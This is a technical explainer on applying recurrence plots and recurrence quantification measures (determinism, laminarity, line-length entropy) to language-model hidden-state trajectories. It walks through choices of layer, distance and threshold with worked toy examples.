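# Measuring recurrence and determinism in language model hidden-state trajectories

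## Hidden-state trajectories and recurrence plots

Recurrence analysis is a family of methods for studying how a changing system returns to earlier states. Physicists and physiologists developed it in the 1980s and 1990s for data such as laboratory measurements and heartbeats. In 2026 researchers began to apply it to large language models, which produce a series of internal vectors as they generate text. The researchers use it to find when that series passes near an earlier point, and whether the returns are isolated accidents, repeats of a whole passage, or signs that the process has stalled.

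Reasoning models generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, more than people can check by reading, and its text does not always faithfully describe the computation behind the answer. In *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026) give both problems as reasons to measure the model's internal vectors instead.

### From tokens to a path

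A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Self-attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

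A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied a small reasoning model whose hidden states each contain 1,536 numbers, so each state is a point in 1,536-dimensional space. The states can be arranged in a grid, with generation steps along one side and layers along the other. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measures change across both steps and layers.

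A hidden-state trajectory is the sequence of vectors h_1, h_2, …, h_T at a fixed layer, with one vector per generated token. Jaca and colleagues call this trajectory "horizontal". A "vertical" trajectory follows a single token up through the layers. It has only as many steps as the model has layers, and each layer has its own weights, so the rule that produces the next vector changes at each step. A horizontal trajectory can run for thousands of steps under the same weights, which makes it much closer to what physicists mean by a system evolving in time.

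Unlike the state of a textbook dynamical system, a single hidden state is not enough to compute the next one, because self-attention draws on the whole context. The full state is the window of vectors H_t that the model holds at step t, and the update rule is H_{t+1} = F(H_t). The trajectory keeps only the newest vector from each window, so two nearly identical hidden states may be followed by quite different ones if their contexts differ. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single hidden states were often noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly, and for some measurements they compared windows of 16 tokens instead.

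### Reading a recurrence plot

Eckmann, Oliffson Kamphorst and Ruelle (1987), in *Recurrence Plots of Dynamical Systems*, introduced the basic tool. It compares every moment of a trajectory with every other. Choose a distance d between vectors and a threshold ε, and set

R(i,j) = 1 if d(h_i, h_j) < ε, and R(i,j) = 0 otherwise.

The resulting table is the recurrence matrix. A black dot for each 1 and a blank for each 0 turn it into a recurrence plot, with time running along both axes. However many dimensions the trajectory has, the plot is flat. Every moment is at distance zero from itself, so the main diagonal is always black and carries no information. With a single threshold the plot is also symmetric about that diagonal. (The 1987 version was only roughly symmetric, because its authors adjusted the radius at each point until it enclosed at least ten neighbours.)

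As an example of how to read the table, suppose a trajectory visits three places in the order A, B, C, A, B, B, B, and that two states count as close only when they are at the same place.

| | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (C) | 4 (A) | 5 (B) | 6 (B) | 7 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2 (B)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **3 (C)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
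| **4 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **5 (B)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **6 (B)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **7 (B)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Outside the main diagonal, 14 of the 42 entries are 1, so the recurrence rate is one third. The entries (1,4) and (2,5) form a short diagonal line because the path went from A to B at steps 1 and 2 and again at steps 4 and 5. In general, a diagonal line of length l means that l successive states each lie near the corresponding state of another stretch of the trajectory, so the trajectory retraces its route at the same speed.

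Column 2 contains a vertical line at rows 5 to 7 because the first visit to B, at step 2, is close to three later steps in a row. Such lines appear when the path lingers in one place. The lingering also fills a solid block at rows and columns 5 to 7. The path visits C only once, so the row and column for C are empty apart from the main diagonal. In a large plot, such gaps appear as white bands.

Marwan, Romano and colleagues (2025) list further patterns in *Recurrence Plots for the Analysis of Complex Systems*, a review first published in 2007. A plot of only isolated points suggests uncorrelated random data. Lines perpendicular to the main diagonal mean the trajectory retraces an earlier stretch backwards, and bowed lines mean it follows the same route at a different speed. If the points thin out towards the corners farthest from the main diagonal, the system is drifting, so its states become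 less alike the further apart they are in time.

Some of these patterns correspond to recognizable features of the generated text. Jaca and colleagues saw blocks along the main diagonal where the trajectory stayed in one region, and the jumps between blocks often coincided with a change of topic. Regular stripes and grids appeared when the model generated highly regular formats, such as numbered suggestions or a repeated template for recommendations. An isolated dot may only mean that the same word appeared in two unrelated sentences. These interpretations come from inspecting plots of one small model by eye, so they are best used as a guide to what to look for.

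### Four reference plots

Analysts usually learn to read recurrence plots by studying systems whose behaviour they already know. Jaca and colleagues include four such plots for comparison with their model.

Periodic motion, such as a point going round a circle at constant speed, gives long, unbroken, equally spaced diagonals. The vertical distance between neighbouring lines is the period.

The Lorenz system, a set of three equations published in 1963, is a standard example of chaos. Its path stays within bounds but never settles into a cycle, and two paths that start close together separate exponentially. Its recurrence plot has diagonal lines, but they are shorter and less evenly spaced than those of a periodic system. If two passes through the same region start a distance δ apart, their separation after t steps is about δe^{λt}, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which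 nearby paths diverge. The passes count as close until their separation reaches the threshold ε, which takes about (1/λ) ln(ε/δ) steps, so faster divergence means shorter lines, as Eckmann and colleagues noted in 1987. They also expected a checkerboard texture, because the Lorenz path circles one of two fixed points for a while and then the other, but it was barely visible in their plot.

White noise is a series of independent random draws, and its recurrence plot is an even scatter of mostly isolated dots. Brownian motion is the running sum of such draws. Each position lies near the one before, so the dots crowd into patches along the main diagonal. Large irregular areas stay white because the path wanders off and may not return for a long time. This plot has plenty of visible structure although every step is random, so visible structure in a plot of text does not by itself rule out a random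 process.

### From physics to text to model internals

The idea of recurrence is much older than the recurrence plot. In 1890, while working on the motion of three bodies under gravity, Henri Poincaré showed that a bounded system whose rule preserves volume almost always returns arbitrarily close to its initial state, infinitely many times. A language model is not guaranteed to preserve volume, so measurement is needed to tell whether its trajectory returns at all.

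*Historical Review of Recurrence Plots* (Marwan, 2017, written in 2008) traces tables that compare all pairs of items in a series back to the 1920s. Several fields reinvented them around 1980 under names such as dot plot and contact map. Eckmann and colleagues applied the idea to the path of a dynamical system to check two assumptions behind the usual calculations, that the system's rule does not change over time and that the recording is much longer than the system's own time scales. In one laboratory data set, the plot showed slow oscillations that the original analysis had missed. Both assumptions are doubtful for a reasoning trace, which has a beginning, a goal and an end.

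For some years, users had to interpret recurrence plots by eye, on low-resolution screens and printers. In the late 1980s, Joseph Zbilut and Charles Webber began to replace visual judgement with counts. They started with the density of dots and the lengths of diagonal lines, and over the next five years developed the recurrence rate, determinism, the longest line, the entropy of line lengths and a measure of trend. *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* (2010) credits this approach, recurrence quantification analysis, to a 1994 paper by Webber and Zbilut and a 2002 paper by Marwan and colleagues. The 2002 paper added measures based on vertical lines, including laminarity, which could detect transitions between kinds of chaos.

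*Orthographic Structuring of Human Speech and Texts* (Orsucci, Walter and colleagues, 2018), which first circulated in 1997, was an early application of recurrence analysis to text. It treated poems and transcribed speech as unbroken streams of letters and counted a recurrence wherever the same three letters appeared again in the same order. Dr. Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham* was the most repetitive text. At the other extreme, the method did not distinguish a Robert Frost poem from a version with its letters shuffled. Determinism in Swedish poems correlated at 0.90 with determinism in their Italian translations, which suggests that the measure captured something about a poem's structure beyond the spelling habits of one language.

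Dale, Duran and Coco (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, moved from letters to words and analysed 8,000 texts from Project Gutenberg. *A Kindergarten Story*, a 1906 children's book, had the highest determinism. They also showed that, for sequences of symbols, the main recurrence measures can be derived from n-gram counts, which record how often each short run of words occurs. High determinism in a text thus means that its author repeats phrases, which n-gram counts can also show.

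This equivalence does not hold for continuous data such as hidden states. A word's vector can change with context, and different words can have similar vectors. A hidden-state trajectory could therefore reveal a return to the same kind of step in new wording, which n-gram counts would miss. This possibility is the main reason to use hidden states, but experiments have to show whether the measures detect such returns or mostly pick up repeated words.

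Recurrence analysis was also applied to neural networks before language models. Bianchi, Livi and Alippi (2016), in *Investigating echo state networks dynamics by means of recurrence analysis*, applied it to echo state networks and knew of no earlier attempt. In these networks, the state at each step feeds into the next through random, fixed connections, and training adjusts only the output layer. Bianchi and colleagues fed a sine wave into a network of 50 neurons and plotted the recurrences of the neurons' activity. While the network was stable, its plot closely resembled that of the input, with diagonals 101 steps apart compared with 98 for the sine wave. When they strengthened the internal connections past a critical point, the plot showed the short, erratic lines of a chaotic system. Across their settings, the longest diagonal grew shorter as the Lyapunov exponent rose. This suggests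 that line lengths could help gauge stability, but the result may not carry over to language models, which run on their own output, because an outside signal drives an echo state network at every step.

In February 2026, Pham and colleagues extended recurrence analysis to language models' internals. They treated the hidden states of reasoning traces as a trajectory and interpreted determinism as consistency and laminarity as stalling. In July, Jaca and colleagues asked whether such trajectories are chaotic. The same month, *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) objected that the measures of Pham and colleagues leave out how far the hidden state moves at each step and how consistently it moves in one direction. The objection is fair, since a recurrence matrix records only whether two states are close.

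### Three senses of "deterministic"

The word "deterministic" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

In dynamical systems theory, a system is deterministic if its current state fixes its next one. Chaotic systems are deterministic, even when they look erratic. The forward pass of a language model, which computes next-token probabilities from the context, is also deterministic in this sense. Whether generation as a whole is deterministic depends on how the program picks a token from those probabilities.

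Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The usual alternative is to draw a token at random, with probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature, T. If the model gives token k a score z_k, the probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(z_k/T). A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches 0. Jaca and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main runs and T = 0.6 for a comparison.

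Even greedy decoding can produce different outputs for the same prompt. Jaca and colleagues cite 2025 work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, who traced these differences to rounding in floating-point arithmetic and to the way graphics processors group requests into batches. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts differ from that point on.

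Determinism (DET) in recurrence analysis is the share of recurrence points that lie on diagonal lines of some minimum length. One can compute it for any sequence, including a random one. The logistic map x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 − x_n) is deterministic, but its plot contains only short, erratic diagonals, so its DET can be low if the minimum length is long. Brownian motion is random at every step, but its DET can be high because dense patches of dots also contain diagonals, as the block of Bs does in the toy table. Similarly, a model sampling at T = 0.6 may produce a monotonous list with a high DET, while greedy decoding, which is deterministic, may produce a varied argument with a low one. Marwan and colleagues write only that diagonal lines mean that the process "could be deterministic".

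*Circular Reasoning* (2026), a paper on models that get stuck repeating themselves, uses "determinism" in another sense. It defines a "Determinism Surge" as a collapse in the entropy of the model's predictions and a sharp rise in token probabilities at the onset of a loop. This is closer to greedy decoding than to DET, since sampling from a distribution with nearly all its weight on one token gives almost the same result as always taking the top one. DET depends only on the positions of the hidden states, not on token probabilities.

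## Choosing the layer, distance and threshold

To turn a reasoning trace into a recurrence matrix, an analyst goes through five steps:

1. Run the model and save the hidden state of every generated token at one layer.
2. Decide whether a point on the trajectory is one token's vector or an average over several tokens.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of points.
4. Choose a threshold ε.
5. Write 1 for each pair closer than ε and 0 for every other pair.

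Pham and colleagues used the last layer, single tokens, cosine distance and a threshold at the 10th percentile of the pairwise distances. They cut traces off at 32,000 tokens. In their limitations section, they call the threshold heuristic and note that other layers may behave differently. Each of these choices can change the plot, sometimes more than changes in the model's behaviour do.

### Layer and unit

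The last layer is a natural starting point because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that layer's vector. For the same reason, two last-layer states may be close mainly because the model is about to write a similar word. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layers of eight models. Each model had several thousand coordinates, of which between 4 and 38 took extreme values on at least half of all inputs. In most of the models, these coordinates make very common tokens such as "the" more likely. Setting all 38 to zero in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reduced its next-token accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%. The coordinates therefore help the model predict the next token, but they also give last-layer states a large component that has little to do with the content of an argument.

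Most models rescale the last layer's output in a final normalisation step, and some software saves the vectors after that step rather than before it. Macocco and colleagues found that large weights in the last layer's normalisation help to produce the extreme coordinates, so the two versions can give different distances. An analyst should record which version the software saved. The analyst should also fix the layer before looking at results, because trying every layer and reporting the best one makes a chance success more likely.

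The next choice is whether each point represents a single token or a window of tokens. Single tokens keep all the detail but give noisy distances, so Jaca and colleagues sometimes averaged the vectors within 16-token windows. Windows of 8 or 32 tokens gave similar results. If a 16-token window slides one token at a time, successive windows share 15 tokens and their averages differ only by (h_{t+16} − h_t)/16. This overlap makes neighbouring points close, which adds a dark band beside the main diagonal of the recurrence plot. Windows that do not overlap avoid this.

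Jaca and colleagues used a larger unit, the sentence. They split the generated text into sentences and passed each one through a separate encoder, a model trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. The resulting trajectory was smoother, but it describes the text rather than the hidden states of the model that wrote it. Averaging the model's own hidden states over each sentence avoids this problem but can erase structure. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) computed one measure of how far languages mix inside a model. For a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, it reached 0.79 on single tokens but was zero at every layer on sentence averages.

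The unit also changes what a diagonal line in the plot means. A line three tokens long may come from a stock phrase, while a line three sentences long comes from a repeated passage of argument.

### Cosine and Euclidean distance

The two usual distances between hidden states x and y are

Euclidean: d_E(x,y) = √(Σ_k (x_k − y_k)²)

cosine: d_C(x,y) = 1 − (x·y)/(‖x‖‖y‖)

where x·y is the sum of the products x_k y_k and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the vectors. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them: it is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (10, 10) are at cosine distance 0, but their Euclidean distance is about 12.7.

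If the analyst first scales every vector to length 1, the Euclidean distance d_E and the cosine distance d_C satisfy d_E² = 2d_C, so both rank all pairs in the same order, as Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) also point out in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. A threshold that admits the closest 5% of pairs therefore gives the same recurrence matrix with either distance. Without the scaling, the choice of distance depends on whether the length of a hidden state carries information the analyst wants to count.

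### Why distances bunch together

Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, which affects how the distances between them are distributed. If two vectors each have m coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the squared Euclidean distance between them is a sum of m independent terms, with mean 2m and standard deviation √(8m). For large m, the distance itself is therefore about √(2m), with a standard deviation of about 1, so the average distance grows with m while the spread stays nearly constant.

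Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 such distances. In 300 dimensions most are around 25 and none is below 20, whereas in 3 dimensions many pairs are close together. With 1,536 coordinates, as in the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, the formula gives a distance of about 55, give or take 1, so every point is almost equally far from every other. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same effect as a loss of contrast between the nearest and the farthest point, so that "nearest neighbour" means little.

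Hidden states are not independent random numbers, so the width of the vectors alone does not determine how much the distances between them bunch together. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared language-model layers whose vectors all have 4,096 coordinates and found that the separation between points still differed from layer to layer. Nielsen and colleagues also found that distances between language-model representations do not always bunch together.

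They did find a related problem called hubness, in which a few points, the hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others without resembling them in any meaningful way. In a recurrence plot, a hub would appear as a dark row and column. Part of that column could look like a vertical line, which usually means that a trajectory is lingering, even though it had kept moving.

### Anisotropy and dominant coordinates

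Anisotropy means that vectors point in some directions more often than others. In language models, hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated states have a high cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance).

Holmström and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They fed the models translated sentences in ten languages and sampled 5,000 pairs at each layer. At the layer where a model's languages mixed most, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In four of the five model families, it rose quickly after the input, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last two. The fifth family, XGLM, was less regular, and one of its models dipped to 0.57 in its middle layers. These figures come from ordinary sentences, so an analyst still has to measure the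 average similarity for reasoning traces.

A simple model shows what such numbers do to a recurrence plot. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a vector μ that all states share and an individual part z_i of length 1, at right angles to μ. The cosine distance between two states is then

d_C = (1 − z_i·z_j) / (‖μ‖² + 1).

If unrelated states have a cosine similarity of 0.99, ‖μ‖² must be 99, so the shared part is about ten times as long as the individual part. Every distance shrinks by a factor of 100. A threshold of 0.1, which looks strict, is then useless. When the average cosine distance is 0.01, at most a tenth of all pairs can be 0.1 or more apart, so the plot is at least 90% black. (The label "ε = 0.1" on a plot by Pham and colleagues refers to their 10% quota, not to a cosine distance of 0.1.)

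In this model the order of the distances does not change, so a threshold that admits a fixed share of pairs is unaffected. Holmström and colleagues found some evidence that real models behave similarly. One of their measures uses each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. When they subtracted the mean hidden state from every vector, this measure changed by only 0.003 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

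Dominant coordinates are harder to deal with because they can change the order of the distances. In the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two directions held at least 98% of the variance at the layer with the most mixing, even where the vectors had 5,120 coordinates. The average squared Euclidean distance is twice the total variance, so those two directions also account for at least 98% of it. At such layers, a simple classifier could not identify a text's language from those two directions, but it was right 96% to 99% of the time when it used the remaining ones. Euclidean distance may therefore give almost no weight to the language of the text.

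A small number of extreme tokens may partly cause this. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that abnormally large values persist from the early layers through the middle ones and fade towards the end. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Suppose the hidden states of two full stops from unrelated sentences both have a value of 1,000 in the same coordinate and random values of about 1 in size in the other 4,095. Their cosine similarity is about 1,000,000/1,004,095, or 0.996. The plot would record a return at every such pair of full stops, whatever the sentences were about.

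The usual fix is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) credits this to Timkey and van Schijndel, who showed in 2021 that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosine similarity. The means and standard deviations should come from a pool of traces, since computing them separately would put each trace on a different scale. However, standardising gives a coordinate that contains mostly noise the same weight as one the model relies on. Another option is to sum absolute differences instead of squared ones, which gives large coordinates less influence.

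### Fixed threshold or fixed recurrence rate

If ε is too large, almost every pair counts as a return, and if it is too small, too few points remain to form lines. *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* advises making ε as small as possible while keeping enough recurrence points, but gives no general rule for finding that value. *Characterization and Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos in Complex Physiological Systems* (2026) lists four rules of thumb for choosing ε: a small percentage of the trajectory's greatest extent, a value that gives a chosen recurrence rate, a value that gives every point a fixed number of neighbours, or a value based on the measurement noise.

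In *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research*, Sale, Macpherson and colleagues (2026) describe the main choice in setting the threshold ε for human movement data. An analyst can apply one ε to all recordings and treat the recurrence rate as a result, or adjust ε until every recording has the same recurrence rate and treat ε as the result. For the first method, they suggest dividing all distances by their mean and setting ε at 15% to 25% of that mean. For both, they aim for recurrence rates of about 2% to 5%.

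A threshold set as a fraction of the mean distance works poorly in high dimensions. In the example with 300 coordinates, a quarter of the mean distance is about 6, and no pair is closer than 20, so the plot would be blank. Krämer, Donner and colleagues (2018), in *Dimension-scalable recurrence threshold estimation*, found the same problem with far fewer dimensions. They described the Rössler system, a standard example of chaos, by vectors of 3 numbers and then of 10. A threshold at 26% of the mean distance gave a recurrence rate of about 4% with 3 numbers, but with 10 it left the plot almost blank, and laminarity no longer revealed a known change in the system's behaviour. A threshold at the 4th percentile of the distances worked in both cases.

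Setting the threshold at a percentile of the distances fixes the recurrence rate. The analyst sorts the off-diagonal distances and sets ε to the value below which the chosen share of them falls. Jaca and colleagues fixed the rate at 3% for some plots and 5% for others, so that differences in scale or choice of distance would not affect comparisons. Pham and colleagues used 10%, at least twice the rate that Sale and colleagues recommend.

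This method makes the recurrence rate uninformative. At a 10% quota, a trace that never repeats itself has as many recurrence points as one that repeats constantly, because its least distant pairs are counted as recurrences. The traces differ instead in ε, which is large for a trace that never returns and small for one that returns closely. Pham and colleagues did not include ε among their classifiers' features, so the classifiers had no direct measure of how close the returns were.

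If the analyst chooses ε to fix the recurrence rate over the whole trace, the rate can still vary from one stretch to the next, as Krämer and colleagues note. Resetting ε to give the same rate in every short window also removes those differences.

### An exact loop under a 10% quota

Suppose a model falls into a loop of p tokens and its hidden states repeat exactly. Each state then matches one state in every p, so the natural recurrence rate is about 1/p. For a trace of N = kp tokens, it is exactly (k − 1)/(kp − 1). With 3,000 tokens, the recurrence matrix has 8,997,000 entries off the main diagonal, and a 10% quota counts 899,700 of them as recurrent.

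| | Period 30 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that match exactly | 297,000 | 1,797,000 |
| Natural recurrence rate | 3.3% | 20.0% |
| Difference from the quota | 602,700 too few | 897,300 too many |

With a period of 30, there are far too few exact matches to fill the quota. The threshold has to rise until it also admits 602,700 entries that pair different positions in the loop, which make up two thirds of all admitted entries. On average, each of the 30 positions is falsely matched with two others.

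In a perfect loop with a period of 5, a fifth of all distances are zero, so the 10th percentile, and therefore ε, is also zero. If a return requires a distance strictly below ε, the recurrence plot is empty. If a distance equal to ε also counts, as in the definition used by Krämer and colleagues, every zero distance is a return and the recurrence rate is 20%, twice the 10% target.

In real loops, the context keeps growing, so the state for a repeated token changes slightly each time. These small, nearly meaningless differences break the ties, and the quota then admits about half of the true matches and rejects the rest. This can cut long diagonals into pieces.

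Using one ε for all traces avoids these problems if the value suits the model and layer. The analyst can pool the distances from many ordinary traces and take a low percentile of the pool as ε. A looping trace then has a noticeably higher recurrence rate than ordinary traces. The pooled distances have to come from the same layer as the traces being analysed, with the same distance measure and standardisation.

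With either method, relying on a single setting is risky. *Combining Machine Learning with Recurrence Analysis for resonance detection* (2024) used recurrence measures to find resonances, a special kind of regular orbit, in simulated systems. At most thresholds the recurrence rate peaked at one resonance, but at the largest threshold it dipped there. The study therefore used ten thresholds, and it recommends covering recurrence rates from about 1% to 20%. *Averaged Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2022) averages the measures over a range of thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on a single value.

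### Computing cost

The number of pairs grows with the square of the trace length. A trace of 10,000 tokens has 100 million pairs, and a table of their distances takes about 400 MB at 32 bits per distance. At 32,000 tokens, the table has just over a billion pairs and takes about 4 GB. The hidden states are much smaller, with 32,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers taking about 0.5 GB. A modern machine can handle one table of this size, but Pham and colleagues analysed 3,600 traces, and comparing several layers multiplies the work again.

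The distance table is symmetric, so half of it is enough. A program can also save memory without changing the result by computing the distances a block of rows at a time, comparing them with ε and storing one bit per pair, which reduces the 4 GB to 128 MB. A percentile threshold has to be known before this pass begins, but a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate it. With a million pairs in the sample, a threshold meant to admit 10% of all pairs will typically admit between 9.97% and 10.03%.

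Storing cosine similarities at 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory but can round many different distances to the same value. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so if a typical pair has a similarity of 0.99, only about 20 steps separate it from a perfect match. It is safer to compute the similarity at 32 bits, subtract it from 1, and then round the result to 16 bits.

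Other ways of reducing the computation lose information. Pham and colleagues computed their time-varying measures in 150-token windows, advancing 15 tokens at a time. For a 32,000-token trace, this reduces the number of comparisons from a billion to about 48 million, but it misses every return to a point 150 or more tokens back. Averaging over sentences of 20 tokens reduces the same trace to 1,600 points and 2.56 million comparisons.

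Principal component analysis replaces the coordinates with the few directions of greatest variance, so each distance takes less computation, but the number of pairs stays the same. Sale and colleagues advise against using it routinely before recurrence analysis because it can distort the distances that the analysis depends on. In the models where two directions hold 98% of the variance, a rule that keeps 98% of the variance would discard all the other directions, including those that identify the language of the text.

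## Determinism, laminarity and line-length entropy

A program can count the diagonal and vertical lines of each length in a recurrence matrix. The standard measures reduce these two sets of counts to a few numbers. The results depend on which lines the program counts, and quite different kinds of reasoning can give the same values.

### The formulas

Let P(l) be the number of diagonal lines exactly l points long, and V(v) the number of vertical lines exactly v points long. An isolated point is a line of length 1. In a simplified notation, the formulas that Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, give for the five main measures are:

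Determinism: DET = Σ_{l ≥ l_min} l·P(l) / Σ_{l ≥ 1} l·P(l)

Laminarity: LAM = Σ_{v ≥ v_min} v·V(v) / Σ_{v ≥ 1} v·V(v)

Trapping time: TT = Σ_{v ≥ v_min} v·V(v) / Σ_{v ≥ v_min} V(v)

Longest diagonal: L_max = the largest l for which P(l) > 0

Line-length entropy: ENTR = −Σ_{l ≥ l_min} p(l) ln p(l), where p(l) = P(l) / Σ_{k ≥ l_min} P(k)

Here l_min and v_min are the shortest lengths that count as a line. The product l·P(l) is the number of points on diagonals of length l, so the denominators of DET and LAM both equal the total number of recurrence points, and both measures are fractions between 0 and 1. They need not add up to 1, because a point can lie on both a diagonal and a vertical line.

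Trapping time is the average length of the vertical lines, an estimate of how long the trajectory stays in one place. The longest diagonal is the longest stretch over which the trajectory retraces an earlier route. ENTR measures how varied the diagonal lengths are. It is 0 if all the diagonals have the same length and ln n if n different lengths are equally common. Tan and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, while Pham and colleagues use natural logarithms, as this report does. A value of 0.69 in natural units is 1 in base 2, so ENTR values from different papers may need converting.

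Vertical lines can carry information that diagonal lines don't. *Recurrence Plot Based Measures of Complexity* (Marwan, Wessel and colleagues, 2002), which introduced laminarity and trapping time, compared 24 heartbeat recordings from just before a dangerous arrhythmia with 24 control recordings. With one choice of settings, the longest vertical line averaged 284 beats before an arrhythmia and 180 in the controls. The longest diagonal line also differed (448 against 286), but the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker.

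### Four sequences of nine states

Readers can check the formulas by hand on short sequences of letters. In the table below, two states are close only if they have the same letter. Both minimum line lengths are 3, and the main diagonal does not count.

| Sequence | Recurrence points | DET | LAM | ENTR | Longest diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCABCABC | 18 | 1 | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 6 |
| AAABBBCCC | 18 | 0 | 0 | no lines | 2 |
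| AAAAAAAAA | 72 | 66/72 ≈ 0.92 | 66/72 ≈ 0.92 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 8 |
| ABCDEFGHI | 0 | undefined | undefined | no lines | none |

The sequence ABCABCABC returns to each state after three steps and again after six. The three-step returns form a diagonal of six points, and the six-step returns form a diagonal of three. Each diagonal has a mirror image across the main diagonal, which makes 18 points, all on lines long enough to count. No letter follows itself, so there are no vertical lines. Marwan and colleagues also saw unbroken diagonals and no vertical lines in the logistic map at a setting where it cycles through three values.

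AAABBBCCC has as many recurrence points as ABCABCABC, so their recurrence rates are the same. Each run of three identical letters fills a three-by-three block. Without the main diagonal, six points remain in each block, and no diagonal among them is longer than two points, so DET is 0.

In AAAAAAAAA, every pair of moments matches, which gives 81 − 9 = 72 points once the main diagonal is excluded. Six of them lie on diagonals of only one or two points, which are too short to count, so DET is 66/72. LAM has the same value because excluding the main diagonal also leaves six points in vertical lines that are too short. The trapping time is 5.5.

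The sequence ABCDEFGHI never returns to any state, so DET and LAM are both 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If a program reports 0 instead, a trace with no returns gets the same DET and LAM as one whose returns never form lines.

ENTR is less intuitive, because AAAAAAAAA, the most monotonous of the four sequences, has the highest value. This does not fit Pham and colleagues' interpretation, in which a high ENTR indicates a varied set of reasoning routines and a low one either a loop or a single dominant line of reasoning.

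Kraemer and Marwan (2019), in *Border effect corrections for diagonal line based recurrence quantification analysis measures*, explain why a periodic system can have a high ENTR. Its diagonals would be infinitely long in an infinite recording, but the edges of the plot cut them off at different lengths, which raises ENTR. If a loop of p tokens runs k times, its diagonals have lengths p, 2p, …, (k − 1)p, all equally common, so ENTR = ln(k − 1) and rises the longer the model repeats the loop. A 30-token loop that fills a 150-token window has an ENTR of ln 4, or 1.39. For the logistic map x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 − x_n), which is chaotic, the formula that Kraemer and Marwan use for the expected entropy also gives 1.39.

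Periodic signals tend to have low ENTR, as Tan and colleagues write, but only after a correction for the edges of the plot. One correction treats every diagonal that touches an edge as if it were as long as the main diagonal. Another discards all but the longest of these diagonals. Either one reduces the ENTR of ABCABCABC to 0. In Kraemer and Marwan's simulations, ordinary counting gave misleading results, but the corrected counts distinguished regular from chaotic motion. For smooth trajectories, they also had to thin each thick band of points to a single line. Without such corrections, a high ENTR in a reasoning trace could mean either varied reasoning or a long loop.

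### The main diagonal

The main diagonal is always an unbroken line as long as the trace. If a program counts it, ABCDEFGHI gets a DET of 1 because all nine of its recurrence points lie on that line. The sequence would be scored as perfectly repetitive even though it never repeats, so analysts usually leave the main diagonal out. Pham and colleagues leave it out of every calculation.

Excluding the main diagonal can reduce laminarity (LAM) from 1 to 0, even for a sequence that lingers in every state. In the recurrence plot of AAABBBCCC, each column has three adjacent points when the diagonal is included, so all 27 points lie on vertical lines of length 3 and LAM is 1. Excluding the diagonal removes one point from each column. The outer columns of each block keep two adjacent points, and the middle column keeps two separate ones. No vertical line reaches the minimum length of 3, so LAM is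 0.

Excluding the main diagonal lowers LAM less as stays get longer. If a trajectory stays in each place for m steps and never returns, LAM without the main diagonal is 1 − 6/(m(m − 1)) for m of at least 3. This gives 0 for three steps, 0.5 for four, 0.8 for six and 0.98 for twenty. The exclusion therefore matters most when a trajectory pauses briefly and often.

Mixing the two conventions gives an impossible result. If a program includes the main diagonal when it looks for vertical lines but excludes it from the total, the LAM of AAABBBCCC is 27/18, or 1.5. Running this sequence through a new program quickly shows which convention it follows.

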